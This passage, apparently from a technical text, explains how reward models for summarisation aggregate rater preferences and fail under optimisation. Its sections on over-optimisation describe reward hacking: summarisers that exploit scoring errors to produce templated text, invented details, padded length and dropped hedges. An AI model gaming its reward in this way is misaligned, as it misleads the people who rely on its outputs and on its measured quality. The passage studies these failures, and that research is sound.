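How often a cycle occurs depends heavily on how similar the raters' preferences are. For three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely or with some responses favoured by a limited amount.

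Raters who have read the same source and instructions do not rank summaries at random, and nearly all of them would put a summary of the wrong article last. The theorem is therefore a better guide to large sets of similar summaries, such as the hundreds of candidates in best-of-N, than to a handful of clearly different ones. A cycle also need not affect the choice of the best summary. In one of Liu, Long and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. They prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but they again assume random rankings.

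### How training averages over hidden differences

Training on pooled comparisons always produces some score, even when the raters want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which quality the rater had in mind. The paper proves that training with the Bradley–Terry loss combines judgements across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of people who prefer it to another option.

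This happens because, at the minimum of the loss, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each summary equals the summary's average win rate in the data. (The proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the order.) A summary's predicted win rate rises with its score, so a summary with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any summary any score. In practice, most summaries appear in the training data only once or twice, so the result describes what training tends towards.

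The Borda count can differ from the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit by reading about a grant they cannot get, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Including the grant then brings an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But customers prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so that answer's fitted score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The same problem would arise in scoring a summary of a college's financial-aid page.

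A better training method would not solve this with the same data. The low-income students would make the same choices whether the grant were worth 2 points to them or 200, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not enough, in general, to rank options by average benefit. They also show that the Borda count averages percentiles. A summary's score depends on how high each rater ranks it among all the alternatives, so a rater for whom an omission would be a disaster has limited influence. This can also be an advantage, since a few people with extreme preferences cannot dominate the result.

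With three or more summaries, the score can go against the majority. Suppose three raters rank the summaries A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B can then score higher than A, although most raters prefer A.

| Summary | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

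Suppose three of five raters rank three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but B has the better average rank because everyone prefers it to C. A reward model trained on these preferences would score B about 0.3 points above A and predict that 58% of raters prefer B, when in fact 60% prefer A. This could happen even if A had the greatest average benefit, for instance because the three raters who prefer it benefit from it a great deal.

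Summary A would score higher than summary B if the data did not include a third summary, C. The ranking of two summaries therefore depends on which others the developers included in the comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about reward models in general. In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 data, about a fifth of the comparisons were between a reference summary and the output of a single early summariser.

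Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example, if the three raters who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would have the highest score. Raters paid by the hour gain little from lying, but users whose feedback shapes a product they rely on might benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the score ranks summaries by average benefit if the raters' deviations from the average are independent from one summary to the next and have the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each. Careless mistakes roughly meet these conditions, but differences in priorities do not, because a rater who cares about faithfulness will mark down every unfaithful summary.

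### Which quality decided the choice

A comparison records which summary a rater preferred, but not why. If the preferred summary is both more faithful and longer, the reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding either faithfulness or length. Only comparisons where one summary is more faithful and the other is longer show which quality matters more to raters, and a dataset may contain few of these.

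Gooding and Mansoor tested whether reward models trained on different parts of the same dataset would reward different qualities. They formed four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from pairs in the 2020 data that had more than one rater. One set had the highest rater agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

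They then scored summaries from SummEval, a dataset in which experts rated machine-written summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles on four qualities. In SummEval, "consistency" means faithfulness, "relevance" means selecting the important content (close to coverage), and "coherence" means structure and organisation. The table shows the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and the experts' ratings, with one version of ROUGE for comparison.

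| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 (no training) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The reward model trained on comparisons with a spread of agreement levels best predicted raters' choices on unseen pairs and had the highest correlations for coherence and relevance. But its correlation for faithfulness was lower than ROUGE's and less than half that of the model trained on high-agreement comparisons. A developer who chose between the models by agreement with raters would have picked one that did poorly on faithfulness.

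Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters tend to agree when one summary is obviously better, so those pairs mainly teach the model to recognise obvious faults, while harder pairs teach it about subtler qualities. They propose generating the easy comparisons automatically and saving human raters for the hard ones. The poor results for the lowest-agreement set show the limit of this idea, since near-ties give a reward model little to learn from.

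The level of agreement may not have caused the differences between the other models. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the set chosen for its spread, yet the models trained on them had correlations for faithfulness of 0.69 and 0.35 respectively. Chance differences between the 2,000 comparisons, or between training runs, could be responsible. If so, relying on a single score would still be a problem, because similar comparisons can produce reward models that give quite different weight to faithfulness. The correlations are also so high that they were probably calculated from the average scores of whole summarisation systems. Correlations for individual summaries would be lower.

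*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the list of numbers that a reward model's final layer turns into a score. The researchers kept the reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from this list. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table gives the accuracy of three of the stronger models on the harder version, in which each dimension has three possible labels.

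| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 71.8% | 51.5% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.8% | 72.8% | 47.0% | 72.6% | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 70.1% | 68.6% | 43.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 66.6% |

No reward model did well on every dimension. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may emphasise some dimensions over others, or that current training methods do not balance them well. Correctness was the hardest of the six dimensions for all three models in the table, which is worrying for summaries. But the data come from general chat, so the benchmark does not test whether a summary is faithful to its source or how much of the source it covers.

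Some of the accuracies are also weak evidence about the reward models. On the easier version, with two labels per dimension, five reward models had the same accuracy for complexity, 90.9%. The most likely explanation is that the classifier gave every response the more common label.

A probe shows what information is available before the final layer, but not how the score uses it. A reward model could represent verbosity very accurately and give it no weight or a great deal. Still, the list of numbers that reaches the final layer contains useful information that the score discards. Huo and colleagues grouped the lists from labelled examples into clusters for each dimension and measured how far each new response was from the nearest cluster. When they trained a language model by reinforcement learning and ignored rewards for responses far from every cluster, it beat its starting model 62.5%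 of the time, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they ignored the same number of rewards at random.

### Models that output more than a score

If hidden differences between raters are the problem, a reward model can output a range of possible scores for each summary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each summary a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices as follows:

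P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The standard deviation represents disagreement in the data and does not have to shrink as more data are collected. A 4-to-3 vote fits a small difference in means with small standard deviations, but it also fits a large difference with large ones, so the model has to learn which is right from patterns across many pairs. For example, a summary that people either love or hate will win about half of its comparisons, whether the other summary is good or bad.

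The researchers tested this on chat data in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness and 0.53 for one trained on both. The lower r² for the combined data revealed its conflicting standards. The same test could show whether a set of summary comparisons mixes raters who put faithfulness first with raters who put coverage first.

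The spread can also guide the choice of a response. A second version of the model gives a probability to each of several possible scores. It can then rank responses by a very low score in their range, which penalises any response that does very badly by one of the standards. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, this version ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower. Applied to summaries, the same method would favour those that no large group of raters dislikes.

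These models recover how much people disagree, but not who disagrees or whether the people who like summary A are the ones who dislike B, because they treat the scores of the two summaries as independent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also has the reward model output a distribution, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each rater, so the reward can differ from person to person. This keeps the information that pooling discards, but the developer needs several choices from each person.

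A single score cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer summary X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A pairwise preference model reads two summaries together and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. It can represent cycles because it doesn't have to give each summary its own score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that adding more scores does not solve the problem if the model then combines them in fixed proportions, because the weighted total is again a single number.

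The drawback is cost. Comparing every pair among 64 summaries takes 2,016 comparisons, while an ordinary reward model needs only 64 scores. The order in which the model reads the two summaries can also affect its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, each vector has two numbers, (a, b), and the preference for response 1 over response 2 is:

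s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response 1 is σ(s). Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of s, so the prediction doesn't depend on which response comes first. If b is 1 for every response, s is a₁ − a₂ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. But if the vectors for X, Y and Z have length 1 and point in three directions 120 degrees apart, s is 0.87 for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so the model predicts each of these preferences with 70% probability. The language model processes each response once, as in an ordinary reward model.

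On a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. This shows that their method can represent cycles, but not how common cycles are among real raters. Their model also outperformed a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench.

Even a perfect pairwise model can't identify the best of X, Y and Z, because there isn't one. If a developer picks the summary with the highest average win rate, the choice follows the Borda count again. Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a summariser whose output people would prefer to any other summariser's at least half the time. For X, Y and Z, that summariser writes each one a third of the time. They argue that this reflects the diversity of raters better than always writing the same one. But the choice is random, so a reader who cares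 most about faithfulness would get the most faithful summary only a third of the time. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model on several pairwise scores at once and keeps them separate for longer, instead of reducing them to one number before each update.

### Raters who share a standard

Much of this would matter little if one score were enough for raters who share a purpose and train together. In that case, their remaining disagreements would mostly be mistakes, which averaging would correctly remove. The 2020 project is a good test of this because its raters were closely trained.

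The best evidence for this view comes from Munos and colleagues, who trained a pairwise model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the 2020 comparisons. On unseen comparisons, the pairwise model was about 78% accurate and the reward model about 76%. If cycles were common in these data, the pairwise model should have had a larger advantage. Even the two-point gap may have another cause, because a model that reads both summaries together can compare their details directly. However, the test used only comparisons that the raters were confident about, and conflicts between qualities are more likely to appear in close decisions.

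Stiennon and colleagues wrote the rating standard themselves, so they shared a purpose as fully as any group of raters could, but they still often disagreed. They agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary from an imitation-trained model and a reference summary, but only about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same summariser trained by reinforcement learning. Many of these differences were probably oversights, since discussion removed most of them. But if the disagreement on the hardest pairs were all due to taste, and opinion divided in the same proportion on every pair, about 23% of people would prefer the summary that the majority rejects. Taste probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. The hardest pairs matter most for improving a summariser that is already good.

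Joint training also removes disagreement only from the data. The people who read the summaries have not had that training, and they may still need different things. Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. For tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour, they thought that researchers' judgements were probably the wrong standard and that members of the affected groups should help set the standard.

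Agreement also does not show which quality decided a comparison. To learn how raters weigh one quality against another, developers need comparisons in which the qualities conflict, or separate ratings for each quality.

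## What happens when a summariser is trained on the score

Researchers usually test a reward model on summaries that already exist. Training then shifts the summariser towards whatever scores higher, including writing that scores well only because of a mistake in the reward model. A summariser can therefore learn to write badly even when the reward model agrees with raters about most existing summaries.

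### The objective

Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the summariser in training, π₀ is the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible summariser for this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each summary keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

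The formula also shows how much change a small β allows. In the main runs, β was 0.05. If summary A scores 0.1 points more than summary B, the optimum multiplies A's odds against B by e², or about 7. If A scores a full point more, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, although a one-point lead only means that the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer A. Training may stop well before this optimum, but it moves the summariser towards it.

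Because the reward comes only at the end of a summary, PPO also trains a second network to predict it from a partial summary. PPO uses these predictions to estimate which tokens made the result better or worse than expected. Stiennon and colleagues started this network from the reward model's weights and kept it separate from the summariser, which reached a lower reward when the two shared weights.

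### Varying the strength of the penalty

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with a range of values of β to find out how far they could trust the score. They used an earlier reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and asked raters to compare the summarisers' output with the reference summaries.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened and the reward rose further, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher rewards went with worse summaries.

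The researchers published samples from a summariser with a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, compared with 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter summariser. Spread over 48 tokens, a divergence of 250 means the trained model made a typical token in its own output about 180 times more likely than the starting model did. For a divergence of 18, the factor is about 1.5.

One post was about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge. Its over-optimised summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", mentions a "reasonable compromise offer", includes a list of the harm done and swearing aimed at the landlord, and ends "pls halp". All eight published samples follow nearly the same template. Each contains "negatively effecting", and six mention a compromise, including the summary of a post about people asking the poster about old scars.

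The template looks like an exaggerated version of a good summary of a Reddit post. It includes the problem, what the poster has tried, why the problem matters and a request for advice. Raters probably rewarded each of these in ordinary summaries, but they had never judged text like this, so their comparisons didn't train the reward model to give it a low score.

### Best-of-N as a gentler test

ROUGE also fails under optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with three reward models using best-of-N, in which the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained model wrote N candidate summaries and each metric picked the one it scored highest. The comparison is fair because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates, not the size of their scores. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and at a much lower level than with the reward models, even though ROUGE could compare each candidate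 with the human-written reference.

The usual formula for how far best-of-N moves from the starting model has a short derivation. Let u be the share of the starting model's summaries that score below a given summary. For a randomly chosen summary, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, the probability density is N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 summaries must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected summaries:

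KL = log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because the average of log u is −1/N. With natural logarithms, the formula gives:

| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |

Generating eight times as many summaries adds only about 2 to the divergence, so the developers would need roughly 180 million summaries of every post to reach 18.

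Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which Stiennon and colleagues had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model can write just two summaries, each with probability 1/2. The best of 8 samples is almost always the better summary, and the true divergence is 0.67, while the formula gives 1.20. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any N. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same summary twice. If no summary has a probability above one in a million, for example, the error at N = 64 is less than 0.01.

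### Laws of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes many human judgements. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons of answers to general instructions. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and tracked the gold score while optimising against the smaller models.

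The gold score first rose and then fell, and two formulas described its path well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b that the researchers fitted to the results:

- best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), so a smaller b allows more optimisation before it falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

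Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the model trained against the reward model mattered less than one might expect, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random errors in the score can't explain the fall. If the reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, a summary whose reward is 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average, because selection favours errors that raise the score as well as good summaries. But expected quality still rises with reward. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse in the kinds of text that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in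 which longer answers are always better. It keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want, because the gold model is right by definition.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Reddit summaries without a separate reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained summarisers directly on the comparisons with DPO and two related methods, at three model sizes and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the results against the reference summaries. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted this curve well. Many of the summarisers with weak penalties performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The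 largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no over-optimisation with one of the three methods.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each summariser's implied scores predicted people's choices. Among models of the same size, this accuracy was not clearly related to how good the summaries were. Developers deciding when to stop training therefore have to judge new summaries from the model instead of relying on its accuracy on old comparisons.

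### How much of the improvement is length

Length is the easiest bias to study because a program can measure it exactly.

Stiennon and colleagues separated length from other differences with a logistic regression on raters' choices. It had two inputs, which summarisers wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In symbols, the model is roughly:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s_A − s_B + c · log(length of A / length of B) )

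Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two summarisers, and c measures how much length matters. When two summaries are equally long, the length ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Setting that term to zero therefore predicts how often people would prefer each summariser if their summaries were the same length.

The researchers used this method to calculate the larger feedback model's length-corrected preference rate of about 65%. With it, they also found that length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser trained on feedback and the one trained by imitation.

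The estimate assumes that extra length helps every summariser equally, but the researchers' results on news suggest that it doesn't. The feedback model's news summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25 out of 7, while the imitation model's averaged 127 characters and scored 4.41. An extra 100 characters was associated with 0.87 more points for the feedback model but only 0.38 for the imitation model. Length would explain about half of the gap in scores at the feedback model's rate and about a fifth at the imitation model's rate. Correcting for length may also remove real improvements, since longer summaries can cover more and feedback training improved coverage most.

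The reward model favoured length slightly more than the raters did. On pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained summariser, it scored the longer summary higher 60.3% of the time, while raters chose the longer one 56.9% of the time. It also undervalued edits that shortened summaries. Such a small difference hardly affects agreement rates, but a summariser trained with reinforcement learning can exploit it in every summary it produces.

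Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a much larger effect outside summarisation. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets of questions and dialogue, sorted the answers into groups of similar length, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The last two columns show how often language models acting as raters preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's.

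| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On all three datasets, rewarding length alone did about as well as using a reward model. The simulated raters may have favoured longer outputs, but that can't fully explain the result. On web questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so led the model to lengthen its answers with description that readers found useful.

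The 48-token limit left the 2020 summaries much less room to grow. This is probably one reason why length explains a third of the improvement in those summaries but almost all of the reward gain on web questions. A summariser without a length limit could behave more like the question-answering models.

### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a concise correct answer averaging about 171 words, an incorrect one averaging about 184, and a correct one that a language model had expanded to about 477. The oldest reward model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one far more often when the correct answer was expanded than when it was concise,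 while several newer models did so less often.

The reward models shared other biases. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". On questions they could otherwise answer, they still favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward models. They averaged a model's internal list of numbers for long answers and for short ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed that direction before the final layer computed the score. When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for agreement with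 the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also caused other problems, such as less agreement with right ones.

Removing one bias may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model by reinforcement learning against one of the newer reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

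| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted the training pressure from length to confidence, because reward models score confident answers higher and hedging takes extra words.

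The experiment is stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation for it. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A length penalty would discourage hedging even if the reward model had no preference for confidence, and it could reduce accuracy by leaving less room for a full answer.

Neither study tested summaries, but a summariser could learn to drop qualifying phrases. A faithful summary of a cautious source needs phrases such as "in mice" or "may reduce". A length penalty lowers the score for including them, and a reward model that undervalues uncertainty does little to offset that.

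Ordinary tests can miss such problems. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whichever direction that had taken. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning depend on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation should be measured within prompts.

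Lamparth and colleagues also proved more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the true quality of every response in the set is available. The proof uses four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, changing only the model that training starts from. The cases get identical scores on the test set but end differently. To tell them apart, developers need to measure quality and other possible biases in what the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of this evidence.

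### When the score leaves a quality out

Optimisation can also damage a quality that the score doesn't measure, even if nobody stands to gain from the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why with a model in which people care about several attributes of the world but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever, and the optimiser can raise the reward further by taking resources from the omitted attributes.

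One paper's main example has four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, and people value the sum of the four. Suppose, for illustration, that the attributes are qualities of a summary, that none can be negative, and that the reward counts only two of them, coverage and fluency.

| Stage | Coverage and fluency | Faithfulness and conciseness | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
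| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the summaries improve overall, because coverage and fluency gain more than the other two qualities lose. After the middle stage, the losses outweigh the gains, but the reward keeps rising. The summaries' true value therefore rises and then falls, as in the over-optimisation experiments.

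Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the overall result becomes worse than any chosen level. The main conditions are that large changes in any direction are impossible or undesirable, that some missing attribute can fall very low, and that optimisation continues to the end.

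These assumptions fit some qualities of a summary better than others. Coverage and conciseness compete directly for space; faithfulness competes with them less directly, although each extra claim is another chance to make a mistake. Developers who use a KL penalty or stop training early also don't fully optimise the score. Raters in 2020 considered accuracy, so the reward model's score partly reflects faithfulness.

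*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to rewards that depend on all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimisation still ends in disaster. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as compression. When many qualities are reduced to one score, very different outputs can receive the same score, and training moves towards whichever is easiest to produce.

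### Whether faithfulness fell in practice

In the 2020 experiments, faithfulness improved at the level of optimisation the researchers chose for their final summarisers. Raters scored the feedback models higher than the imitation models for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, compared with 20% of those from the imitation model and 23% of the references.

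Copying does not seem to explain the larger model's better accuracy. On a measure of how many word pairs a summary shares with the post in the same order, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored 46.0% and its imitation-trained counterpart 48.9%. The smaller feedback model copied a little more than its counterpart, at 53.3% against 49.0%. By contrast, the "smart copiers" of 2019 were accurate largely because they copied whole sentences.

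Summaries became less faithful under heavy optimisation. In one sample, the reference summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive about her use of social networks. The over-optimised summary describes her as "obsessively snooping through personal stuff", which appears to reverse who is hiding something from whom. Another sample concerns someone who lost their job almost a year ago. The over-optimised summary describes a "kid" who puts off looking for work for medical reasons, which the reference does not mention. Stiennon and colleagues note that the samples still give the rough gist of the posts.

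Faithfulness rose at first but had fallen by the time optimisation became extreme. The 2020 paper does not report accuracy ratings for the stages in between, so we cannot tell from it whether faithfulness falls before people start to dislike the summaries overall. That order would be more dangerous, because an invented detail in a fluent summary is much harder to notice than an ending like "pls halp".

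A quality can also survive training when the reward has no separate term for it. Faithfulness did in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, where an invented detail could lead to the wrong decision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies most strongly when the summariser can increase its reward by sacrificing a quality that the reward leaves out.

### The KL penalty, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty limits how far the summariser moves, which prevents the worst over-optimisation if β is large enough, but it doesn't correct the score. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the gold score depended only on the divergence reached in training, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

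The KL penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, because it penalises unlikely text whether its style or its false claims make it unlikely. It is therefore only a rough substitute for one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, which is to hold every quality the score leaves out at its starting level. That would remove the problem in their model. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, answers to web questions shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but length hardly changed on the other two datasets. On all three, the simulated raters preferred the results of ordinary training.

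Ensembles of reward models reduce only the errors that their members don't share. If every member has learned from the same raters to prefer longer summaries or overlook invented details, combining them does little to correct this.

New comparisons can correct errors that appear only after the summariser has changed. If raters see several summaries that end in "pls halp", the next reward model can learn to score them low. Using their reinforcement-learning formula, Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing training into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. Four rounds would therefore add about 1.4 · b · d. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. In this calculation, the extra rounds do not change the loss from ordinary random errors.

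After the experiment with different values of β, Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,600 new comparisons to the training data, about 12,000 of which included a summary from a summariser trained against the earlier reward model. They did not report repeating the experiment with the final reward model, so it is unclear how much further they could have optimised before quality fell.

New comparisons also repeat the raters' mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most factual errors in assertive texts. If a summariser learned to write more assertively, more comparisons from raters like these could reinforce the habit. The researchers would need to check the summaries against their sources more carefully, or ask raters about faithfulness separately.

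## Scoring each quality separately and combining the scores

A developer can score faithfulness, coverage and conciseness separately instead of training a model to give one overall score. Each summary then has a list of scores, or vector. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning still depend on judging which of two summaries is better, so the developer also needs a rule for combining the scores. The table applies three common rules to three summaries of the same source, with each quality scored from 0 to 1.

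| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.40 | 0.342 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.343 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.767 | 0.50 | 0.404 |

From best to worst, the mean ranks the summaries R, P, Q, the minimum ranks them Q, R, P, and the product ranks them R, Q, P. The scores are the same each time, so the rankings differ only because of the rule used to combine them. Raters who compare P with R also weigh the qualities against each other, but they record only their choice, whereas a developer who combines separate scores has to write the trade-off down.

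Small changes to the weights can also change which summary wins. If faithfulness counts for 36% of the total instead of a third, and the other two qualities share the rest equally, P overtakes R. But Q can't win under any set of weights. Mixing 45% of P's scores with 55% of R's gives about 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.70 for coverage and 0.87 for conciseness. All three are higher than Q's scores, so at least one of P and R must beat Q whatever the weights. A developer who wants summaries that are reasonably good at everything needs a rule other than a weighted mean.

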